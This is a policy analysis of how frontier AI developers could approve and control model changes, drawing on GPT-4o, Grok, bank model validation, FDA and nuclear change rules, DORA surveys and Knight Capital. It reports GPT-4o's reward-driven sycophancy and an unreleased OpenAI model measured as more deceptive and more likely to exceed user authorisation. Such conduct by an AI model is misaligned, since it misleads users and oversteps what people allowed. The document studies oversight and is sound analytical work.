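By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross one. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so it would be a weak trigger for many internal variants. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. TechCrunch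 reported that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as independent of any safety incident.

### How OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when reviewers may object to a change but cannot block it. The updated version, which OpenAI rolled out on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in a post called *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

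OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept excessive agreeableness in check. User ratings can reward flattery because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

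OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured excessive agreeableness, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test and trial results. No one bypassed the review, but OpenAI overruled the testers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

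OpenAI's rollback worked fairly well because the previous version was still available. On the evening of 27 April, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. This was faster than restoring the old model, but only the old weights removed the cause. Staff began restoring the old model the next day, and this took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block the launch, even when the evidence was testers' judgement and the metrics looked good. It also planned to test for excessive agreeableness, add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

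There is some evidence that developers now give more weight to a model's behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. These were measured results, so the decision was easier than if only a few testers had been uneasy. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, and each resulting model will need its own review.

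### How xAI's staff changed Grok without approval

At xAI, employees changed the Grok chatbot without the required approval. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction, but its controls did not stop another unauthorised change three months later.

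In the early hours of 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. The account began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change violated its internal policies and that the person, whom it did not publicly name, had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. That process should have prevented the change, but it did not stop someone with the right access from putting a new prompt into use.

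A server that checks a signed manifest could have rejected the altered prompt, as long as the manifest covered prompts and the employee who altered the prompt could not switch the check off. A rule about approving training jobs would not have helped, because nobody trained a model.

xAI promised additional measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts. Publication lets outsiders criticise the approved instructions, but it would not necessarily expose a secret change, because they cannot check that the published prompt is the one in use. The monitoring team addresses that problem more directly, although it can act only after Grok has started to give bad answers.

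Grok failed again in July 2025, when it published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update to code that ran before the request reached the model, and said the language model itself was not the cause. Outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, had made the bot imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. It did not describe the update as unauthorised, so stricter rules about who may edit a prompt might not have prevented the failure. To catch the problem, reviewers would have had to test the complete instructions that reached the model, including anything added by other software.

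## Independent validation of model changes in banks

OpenAI could release the flattering version of GPT-4o because its testers could object to the change but not block it. Bank supervisors have tried since at least 2011 to give model testers more power than that. Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate how much a portfolio might lose. Someone in the business often wants a particular result, because a lower risk estimate leaves room for more lending or trading. Independent validation is testing by people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval.

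### What the 2011 guidance asked for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance known as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates" (quoted in RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI*, 2026).

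Under this definition, a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is a model, but a program that rejects every applicant under 18 is not, because it follows a fixed rule and estimates nothing. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* describes a 2021 OCC handbook that warned banks against neglecting complex tools outside the definition. IBM's example is a method for sorting customers into clusters, which may not count as a model but can do real damage if a bank uses it to rate customers' risk.

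A bank that followed the guidance would handle an important model roughly like this:

1. It enters the model in an inventory, with its owner and its purpose.
2. It assigns the model to a tier according to how much depends on it.
3. Validators examine the design and the data, test the calculations, and compare the model's estimates with what later happened.
4. They reject the model or approve it for stated uses, often with limits.
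5. The bank monitors the results, and validators test the model again after a material change or a set period.

The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year to check that its earlier validation still held. This review could be much lighter than a new validation. IBM gives a full revalidation every two years as an example for high-risk models. Its Japanese edition, *モデル・リスク管理に対するOCCの期待の進化*, adds that the handbook let banks define routine updates that did not need revalidation.

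The OCC (2011) regarded validation as critical but insufficient without board oversight and suitable incentives. The Federal Reserve's letter of the same year called the guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with trading profits has poor incentives, one who has never worked with derivatives may lack the competence to judge a derivatives model, and one whom the head of trading can ignore has no influence.

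### What US regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC withdrew its handbook.

Most of the old ideas remain. A model's materiality now depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business its output affects. Material models warrant rigorous oversight, while the bank may only need to identify immaterial models and watch for signs that they are becoming important. Validation generally comes before first use, and the timing of later validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. People who challenge a model need expertise, sufficient independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change.

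The new guidance is looser in other respects. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They also consider the rigour of a validation more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. That is sensible for a small bank with few specialists, but it puts a lot of trust in people who may share a manager with the model's builder.

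The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and too changeable. Banks are supposed to choose controls for them through their ordinary risk management. On 4 November the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) stresses.

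The framework's controls depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). Changing an agent's authority can therefore change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same, according to Steptoe. Under the framework, a single validation may also not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with updates or new prompts.

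### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23, which also covers insurers.

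| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | What counts as a model | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 | Replaced in April 2026 | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Not mentioned |
| US, SR 26-2 | In use, but not enforceable | Complex quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Quantitative methods, even if their inputs or outputs are qualitative | Not excluded |
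| Canada, E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Methods that process data to generate results, including AI and machine learning | Included if it meets this definition |

The British and Canadian definitions suit language models better, because a written answer is not a quantitative estimate. The PRA also expects banks to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for their framework, and to consider how hard a model is to explain when they assign it to a tier. If validators find serious faults, a bank can restrict a model's use instead of fully approving or refusing it. These regimes all rely on banks to sort their own models by importance, much as SB 53 relies on AI developers to decide which modifications are substantial.

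### JPMorgan's new risk model

An independent review group at JPMorgan examined a model change in 2012 and approved it anyway. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, also had traders in London running a portfolio of credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank gave its own account in the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a more critical one, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

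The model in question calculated value at risk, or VaR, a common measure of how much a portfolio could lose. JPMorgan reported the daily loss $L$ that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 percent of trading days:

$$P(L > \text{VaR}) = 0.05$$

The traders wanted a new model because they believed the existing one overstated the portfolio's risk. Work on the replacement began in 2011 and became urgent in January 2012, because the office's growing positions had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, partly because they expected the new model to lower the bank's VaR.

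The man who built the model had never built one of this kind, and the bank did not give him the help he asked for. He reported to the trader who had ordered the work.

**How the bank approved the model.** JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading desk, did only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with actual results). It noticed that the calculation relied on error-prone spreadsheets and manual steps, but approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process. The office never did, and the task force found that nobody had checked. It also found that the group had no good reason to believe the timetable, and some evidence that pressure from the investment office had hurried the review.

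According to the Senate subcommittee, the office's VaR then fell almost immediately from $132 million to $66 million, although the risk of its positions had not halved.

**What was wrong with the spreadsheets.** Staff copied in data by hand and frequently changed formulas and code. One formula was supposed to measure the change in a rate relative to the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum:

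$$\text{intended: } \frac{x_1 - x_0}{(x_1 + x_0)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \frac{x_1 - x_0}{x_1 + x_0}$$

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8 percent instead of the correct 9.5 percent, and its result was always exactly half of what it should have been. The task force thought this probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered VaR, but could not establish how much it lowered VaR. The mistake does not explain all of the fall in January, because the new method would have given a lower figure even without it.

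The task force could not tell when the error entered the spreadsheet either. If someone introduced it after January, even a perfect review would have missed it. To prevent that, the bank would have needed to lock the approved version and keep a record of every later edit.

JPMorgan first reported that its investment office's average first-quarter VaR was $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The corrected average for that office alone was higher than the original limit for the whole bank.

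### Losses from the trades and losses of control

The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, but the VaR model did not cause those losses directly. The traders had orders to reduce the capital that the portfolio tied up. Closing positions would have been expensive, so they added new ones meant to offset the old. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. It was then too large to sell quickly, and it lost money as prices moved against it.

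The faulty model removed a warning while there was still time to act on it. Under the old model, the office would have remained over its limit, and someone would have had to cut the positions or openly approve more risk. It is hard to know which they would have chosen, since managers had already raised the limit once. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits, across five measures, in the first four months of the year. When another risk measure showed a possible annual loss of $6.3 billion, a risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The bank might well have ignored this warning too, so nobody can say exactly how much of the losses the model caused.

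The case shows that separate reporting lines are not enough. The Model Review Group was formally independent and found the key weakness, but it accepted a promise to fix it later. If the approval had been set to expire unless the automation was finished by a fixed date, the bank would have had to review the model again.

### Checking estimates against outcomes

A bank has one major advantage over an AI developer, because it can check a VaR model against actual profits and losses every day. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution and a model reports half the correct VaR. Losses will then exceed the reported figure on about 20.5 percent of days instead of 5 percent. In a quarter with 60 trading days, the bank would expect about 12 such days instead of 3, so validators could see that something was wrong without understanding the model's formulas.

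Even this check depends on honest reporting of outcomes. JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter results because the traders had valued some positions too favourably. If the people being checked also report the actual losses, a bad model can look accurate. A frontier developer would face the same problem if it used one variant to judge a closely related variant's behaviour.

A general-purpose model has no single outcome to compare with a forecast. It may write code in the morning and summarise legal documents in the afternoon, and staff may never learn that an answer was wrong. Serious misbehaviour is also rare. Suppose a variant gives no harmful answers to 330 test requests. With 95 percent confidence, its true rate on requests of that kind is below about

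$$1 - 0.05^{1/330} \approx 0.9\%$$

At 10,000 similar requests a day, that would still allow 90 harmful answers. The figure also doesn't cover other kinds of request, or an agent that behaves well until it gets access to a new tool.

Comparing a variant's outputs with outcomes still works when the variant has a narrow job. A company that uses a distilled model only to review code can count the bugs that people later find in code the model passed. The OCC's framework encourages banks to narrow a system's job. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes purpose statements that specify, in testable terms, who may use a system, which data it may reach and when a person must step in. A use approved for internal research may need another review before real decisions depend on it, which is close to a rule for promoting a variant from one use to another.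 For a general assistant, though, a statement narrow enough to test would exclude much of what makes the assistant useful.

The speed of model changes is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues argue that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, while assurance about decision rights and oversight lasts longest. They doubt that auditors can examine every version of a model that changes rapidly before release. Validators at a frontier company would probably have to spend much of their time on the test suite and the approval process, and examine only the most important variants themselves.

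### Who stands behind the validators

Supervisors may ask to see a bank validator's work, so a manager who wants to overrule a validator has to consider how that will look to an examiner. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported that US regulators were asking banks how they limit AI agents, approve their actions and shut them down. Gomez and colleagues found that frontier AI companies' internal use of unreleased models remains largely outside external assurance.

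Bank supervision has weaknesses too. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for not questioning JPMorgan's new model, even though it sharply cut the reported risk, and for not following up on the limit breaches. The new US guidance also gives validators less support, because a bank no longer risks criticism merely for departing from it. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked regulators to reverse other policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers.

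Bank supervisors can impose heavy penalties after a failure. US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in 2013 over the London Whale trading losses. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a frontier AI developer departs from its own framework or fails to publish a required report. Outside assessors and internal auditors who report to the board can give a frontier company's validators some support, but most of them are there at the company's choice.

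### Bank practices that suit model variants

A frontier AI company could adopt several practices now because they don't depend on a numerical forecast or a strong supervisor. The examples here apply them to model variants only as an illustration.

| Bank practice | Use for a frontier variant | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Lists every variant that people or agents can use | The lineage record supplies the parents and teachers |
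| Tiers based on exposure and purpose | A small fine-tune that many teams rely on gets a full review | Dangerous capabilities count even if few people have access |
| Validation before first use | Testers examine the exact checkpoint before promotion | Risky training also needs approval before it starts |
| Limits on use | Approval covers named tasks, tools and users | The serving system has to enforce the limits |
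| Revalidation after a material change | New weights, prompts, tools or permissions lead to new tests | Testers compare the variant with the last fully assessed model |
| Comparison with outcomes | Works for narrow jobs with measurable results | General models need adversarial tests and monitoring as well |

Tiering needs the most adjustment. A bank can treat a model as unimportant if no significant decision depends on it, but a helpful-only model with three users could do great harm if stolen. Materiality for a frontier variant therefore has to include what a malicious person could do with it.

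Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of their models, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. Variants have more in common than most bank models do. If ten internal tools are trained from one teacher model, a fault in that teacher could affect all of them, and approving each tool separately would not reveal this.

Banks sometimes need to use a model before validation is finished. The guidance allows this for urgent business needs if the bank informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A frontier company could likewise permit early use of a low-risk variant. Given JPMorgan's experience, it should record which tests remain, who will do them, and the date on which the serving system will withdraw the variant if they are unfinished.

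Validators also need the time and authority to do more than sign off. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC does not regard clicking a button as meaningful oversight. A reviewer must be able to understand a system's actions and to reject, change or stop them. Reviewers who sign off on new model variants at a frontier company would need the same time and authority.

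The closest counterpart to JPMorgan's VaR model is the grader that scores a variant's answers, rather than the variant itself. Suppose a company allows a variant to give harmful answers to at most 5 percent of 330 test requests, or 16 answers. The grader flags 20 answers, or 6.1 percent, so the variant fails. The team complains that the grader is too strict and proposes a new one, which flags only 9 of the same 330 answers, or 2.7 percent.

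The team may be right, just as JPMorgan's traders may have been right that their old model was too conservative. But the variant has not changed, so the validators should explain the difference before they accept the lower figure. They read every answer that either grader flagged. The new grader passed 12 answers that the old one had flagged, and flagged 1 that the old one had missed. The validators judge 8 of those 12 to be harmful and 4 to be harmless, and they agree with the new grader that the 9 answers it flagged are harmful. The correct total is therefore 17, or 5.2 percent, which means that the old grader was too strict, the new one is too lenient, and the variant still fails.

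## Approving changes in advance, and what approval costs

Validators can read 21 disputed answers in an afternoon, but no company has enough staff to review every variant that closely. Suppose staff at a frontier company start 400 fine-tuning runs a week, and two people each spend 30 minutes reviewing each request. The reviews would take 400 hours a week, or full-time work for ten people, and most of the requests would closely resemble last week's. The company could save much of this time by approving a class of similar changes once, with conditions. US regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants both allow something like this, in different ways.

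### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before they go on sale, and manufacturers may need another authorisation for a significant change. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance PCCP Streamlining FDA Approval AI Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this system suits AI software poorly because the software may need repeated adjustments. With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make changes the FDA has already approved without seeking a separate authorisation for each one, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

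The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a version from December 2024. The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

1. The manufacturer describes the modifications it plans to make.
2. It sets out a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them.
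3. It assesses the impact of the modifications.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans from one make of scanner. Its plan lists a single modification, retraining the software for two more makes. Under the protocol, each new version must find at least 92 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of 400 scans, both overall and for each make. In the impact assessment, the company notes that retraining could make the software worse on scans it already handles, and explains that the separate results for each make would reveal this.

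The retrained software finds 372 of the 400 strokes, or 93 percent, but only 88 of the 100 strokes on scans from the original make. It therefore fails the test, and hospitals keep the old version. The company adds more scans from the original make to the training data, and the next version passes. The company can then release it to hospitals without applying to the FDA again. Because the company committed to the 92 percent minimum before it saw any results, it could not decide afterwards that 88 percent was good enough.

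If the company later wanted the software to find tumours as well, the plan would not cover the change. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission. The guidance also covers labelling and the manufacturer's quality system, so a company with a plan still has other duties.

### How a nuclear operator decides whether to ask

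The FDA approves a list of changes, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the operator of a plant make any change that does not meet certain criteria. The rule, known as 10 CFR 50.59, is in force and binding. Its text appears as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the online edition of US federal regulations. The comparison is with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the evidence that its safety systems would cope. In outline, the operator works through these steps:

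1. It screens the proposal. A modification counts as a change only if it affects a function in the plant's design, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New carpet in an office would not count.
2. It checks whether the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications in its licence. If so, it must ask the NRC.
3. It evaluates the change against eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead.
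4. If the change meets none, the operator can proceed, but it must write down why it did not need permission.

The table groups the eight criteria and adds a comparable question for a fine-tune. The questions are an illustration.

| The operator must ask the NRC if the change would | Comparable question for a fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions | Does the variant misbehave more often than the last fully assessed model? |
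| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either | Would new tools, permissions or users make the same misbehaviour more harmful? |
| Make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result | Could the variant misbehave in a way that nobody has tested? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Does the change weaken a refusal, a classifier or the isolation that the assessment relied on? |
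| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | Does the team want a different test or grader? |

The last criterion would have helped JPMorgan. It lets an operator change its method of evaluation without asking only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose. A new risk model that halved the reported risk would have failed the first condition, and the bank would have needed outside approval before relying on it.

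The word "minimal" leaves room for judgement. The Federal Register (1999) describes an older version of the rule, under which an operator had to seek approval whenever a change raised an unreviewed safety question. The present criteria allow very small increases in risk, which spares the NRC many trivial applications but also means that small changes can add up. The rule treats the safety analysis as already including changes the operator has evaluated since its last update, so the baseline moves with each one. An AI developer that copied this feature would also need to compare each new variant with a fixed reference, the last fully assessed model.

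Nuclear operators assess their own changes, much as AI developers do under California's SB 53, but they document their decisions better. They must send the NRC summaries of their evaluations at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, so an inspector who disagrees with a decision can read the reasoning behind it. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains to inspectors which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval.

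### An envelope for fine-tunes

A frontier company could define an envelope, meaning limits within which staff can fine-tune a model without a new approval for each run. No law or company policy discussed here contains one, so the terms below are illustrative. They follow the FDA's three parts and apply to A-3, the assessed assistant from the earlier lineage example, which complied with 7 of 330 harmful requests.

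| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Supervised fine-tuning of A-3 for one team's internal tool, using the standard script and datasets from an approved list. No merging, distillation or weaker safeguards. At most 1% of the original compute along any lineage. |
| Protocol | The scheduler checks the hashes of the parent, data and script. The finished variant may give at most 14 harmful answers to the 330 requests and must make at least 90 safe choices in 100 agent scenarios. Two reviewers audit a random 5% of runs. |
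| Impact assessment | A safety reviewer describes what could go wrong across the whole class, for example several tools losing the same refusals, and which test would reveal it. |

The tiers suggested earlier require another person's signature on even the smallest job. Under the envelope, people sign off on a job's inputs instead. Two reviewers read each dataset before it is added to the approved list, so an engineer acting alone cannot train A-3 on data of her own choice. It would be much harder for her to make a private helpful-only model than if the company exempted small jobs.

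The envelope also needs conditions that end it, because reviewers approved it on assumptions that may stop being true.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A variant fails a test or reaches the compute limit, or its team wants more users or tools | That variant needs ordinary approval |
| Someone changes the script, the tests or the grader | New runs stop until reviewers renew the envelope |
| More than six variants fail the harmful-request test in one week | New runs stop while reviewers look for a common cause |
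| An audit finds a serious fault that the tests missed | New runs stop, and staff retest the existing variants |
| A-3 loses its approval | The company withdraws every variant made from it |
| 90 days pass | The envelope expires |

If 95 percent of the 400 weekly runs fit inside envelopes like this one, reviewers have to read only 20 requests in full. They also audit 5 percent of the other 380, which is 19 runs. At one hour of combined reviewer time for each, the total is

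$$20 \times 1 + 19 \times 1 = 39 \text{ hours}$$

instead of 400. The company should spend some of the savings on the 20 unusual requests, since 30 minutes is very little time to examine a reinforcement-learning run or a new teacher model. If both reviewers spent three hours on each, the weekly total would rise to 139 hours, still about a third of the original figure. These totals leave out the work of reading new datasets and writing the envelopes, which is heavy at the start but falls as teams reuse them.

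Audits at this rate work slowly. An engineer who slips one bad run a week into the envelope has a 5 percent chance of an audit each time. Over ten weeks, the chance that reviewers pick at least one of her runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The automated tests therefore have to catch most of the problems, so their limits need to be set carefully. A variant exactly as safe as A-3 has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of giving 15 or more harmful answers, so about two of 380 safe variants would fail each week by chance. Pausing after two failures would therefore be excessive, but seven would suggest a real fault. A variant twice as likely as A-3 to comply with harmful requests would still pass more than half the time. With 3,300 requests and a limit of 100 harmful answers, the test would almost always distinguish this variant from a safe one. Machines can run and grade the extra requests, so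 the larger test takes little reviewer time.

### Why a general model is harder to enclose

The stroke software performs one task, so its manufacturer can choose a test that covers nearly all of its intended use. Even a test of 3,300 harmful requests covers only a small part of what could change in a general assistant.

Under the nuclear rule, an operator can judge whether a new pump makes possible "an accident of a different type" because engineers have spent years describing the types that could occur. When a language model is fine-tuned, nobody can usually rule out a new type of failure, because narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. If reviewers took the question literally, every fine-tune would need full approval, but if they answered "no" whenever they couldn't think of a new type of failure, the question wouldn't help them decide which changes need approval.

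The FDA's approach seems the better model for AI developers because a list of permitted changes excludes anything nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden effects would let through. The drawback is that useful changes not on the list have to wait for a full review.

A company can set a wider envelope for a variant if it limits the variant's job. For example, a model might only label bug reports, with the software around it accepting nothing except one of eight labels. Even if the model were severely misaligned, it would have few ways to do harm as long as it stayed behind that interface, so its envelope could reasonably permit more compute and a wider choice of data. The approval would include the interface restriction, so removing that restriction would take the model outside the envelope.

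### What the surveys found about outside approval

Pre-approval would be easier to accept if ordinary approval prevented few failures. Software companies have long debated how many it prevents. Many of them send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves other teams' work. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now part of Google Cloud, has used surveys to study the effects of such approval. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and those who run it cooperate closely, usually with automated tests and frequent releases.

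DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people about their teams and sorted the teams into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes caused a failure. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

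DORA also tested the hypothesis that slow approval may lead teams to save up their work and release it in large batches, which are riskier because more can go wrong at once. Its survey data supported this. The same could happen at an AI company if engineers combined three experiments in one training run to avoid requesting approval three times, and then could not tell which experiment had damaged the model.

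The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four measures concern speed, and waiting for a board makes any team slower, so part of the result follows from how DORA defined performance. The lowest group was also small, at 12 percent of the sample, or roughly 120 people. The figure does not mean that these organisations had 2.6 times as many failures.

The survey also can't show what caused what. DORA surveyed everyone at a single point in time, and the same people described both their approval process and their results. DORA notes that a company may set up a board after several bad releases. This would produce a link between boards and poor performance even if boards were harmless. DORA found respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Its 3 percent margin of error accounts for chance, but not for differences between people who answer a DevOps survey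 and those who don't.

The earlier research behind the claim is less clear than later summaries suggest. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) drew on more than 9,200 responses, again without a random sample. One of its contributors wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) that outside approval greatly affected throughput "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". But stability in that survey meant the time a team took to recover from a failure. Puppet Labs found no correlation between the share of changes that failed and any specific practice. DORA nevertheless cites the survey as evidence of a link between heavyweight approval and failure rates. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reports no correlation between outside approval and failed changes in data from 2014 to 2017,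 which fits the 2014 result better.

*Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses company records, which are more reliable than opinions on this point. It analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of the nearly 68,000 "major" ones. Advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

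The FCA reasonably asks whether such boards provide much assurance, but a high approval rate does not show that they provide little. About 96 percent of the major changes that firms made caused no incident, so even a board that could predict every incident would have approved most requests. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. A better test would be whether the changes that a board rejected or sent back were the dangerous ones, and the FCA's figures do not show this. Major changes are also inherently harder, so their higher failure rate is not evidence that boards do harm.

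This evidence counts mainly against committees that are removed from the work and review every change, not against having a second person look at a change. DORA agrees that no individual should control a change from start to finish, and recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests. The FCA found fewer problems at firms whose governance had been in place for more than a year. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management is associated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board is not.

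The findings of these surveys apply only partly to AI models. The surveys measured slow releases and service failures, which people usually notice and can often reverse. They did not measure deliberate misuse by insiders or the theft of a dangerous model. A company has a better reason to make engineers wait for approval of a helpful-only variant than of a new button on a website, even if the same wait would be wasted on most fine-tunes.

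### The missing check at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update that nobody double-checked. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The update changed SMARS, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, staff had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

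From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer registered when customer orders had been filled. SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

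Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool did not show the account's $2 million limit and could not stop the orders.

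Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those as well. They assumed the older version was safe, but it was safe only when the setting had its old meaning. An AI company could make a similar mistake by restoring an earlier checkpoint while leaving the new system prompt and tools in place. It should test the whole earlier configuration before it needs to restore it.

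The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the disaster. It would have taken a few minutes. An advisory board would probably not have helped, because a board decides whether a change is a good idea, and the mistake happened when someone carried it out. The case therefore fits DORA's findings better than it first appears to, since the useful check was small and close to the work. A program could have done it automatically by comparing the hashes on all eight servers, just as a model server can compare weights and settings with a signed manifest.

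We can't tell from one case how often double-checks prevent failures, because nobody counts the unchecked updates that go well. But the Knight case shows how much damage a fast automated system can do while people look for the cause. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. An automatic stop would have limited the loss whatever the cause, including any that a reviewer would have missed.

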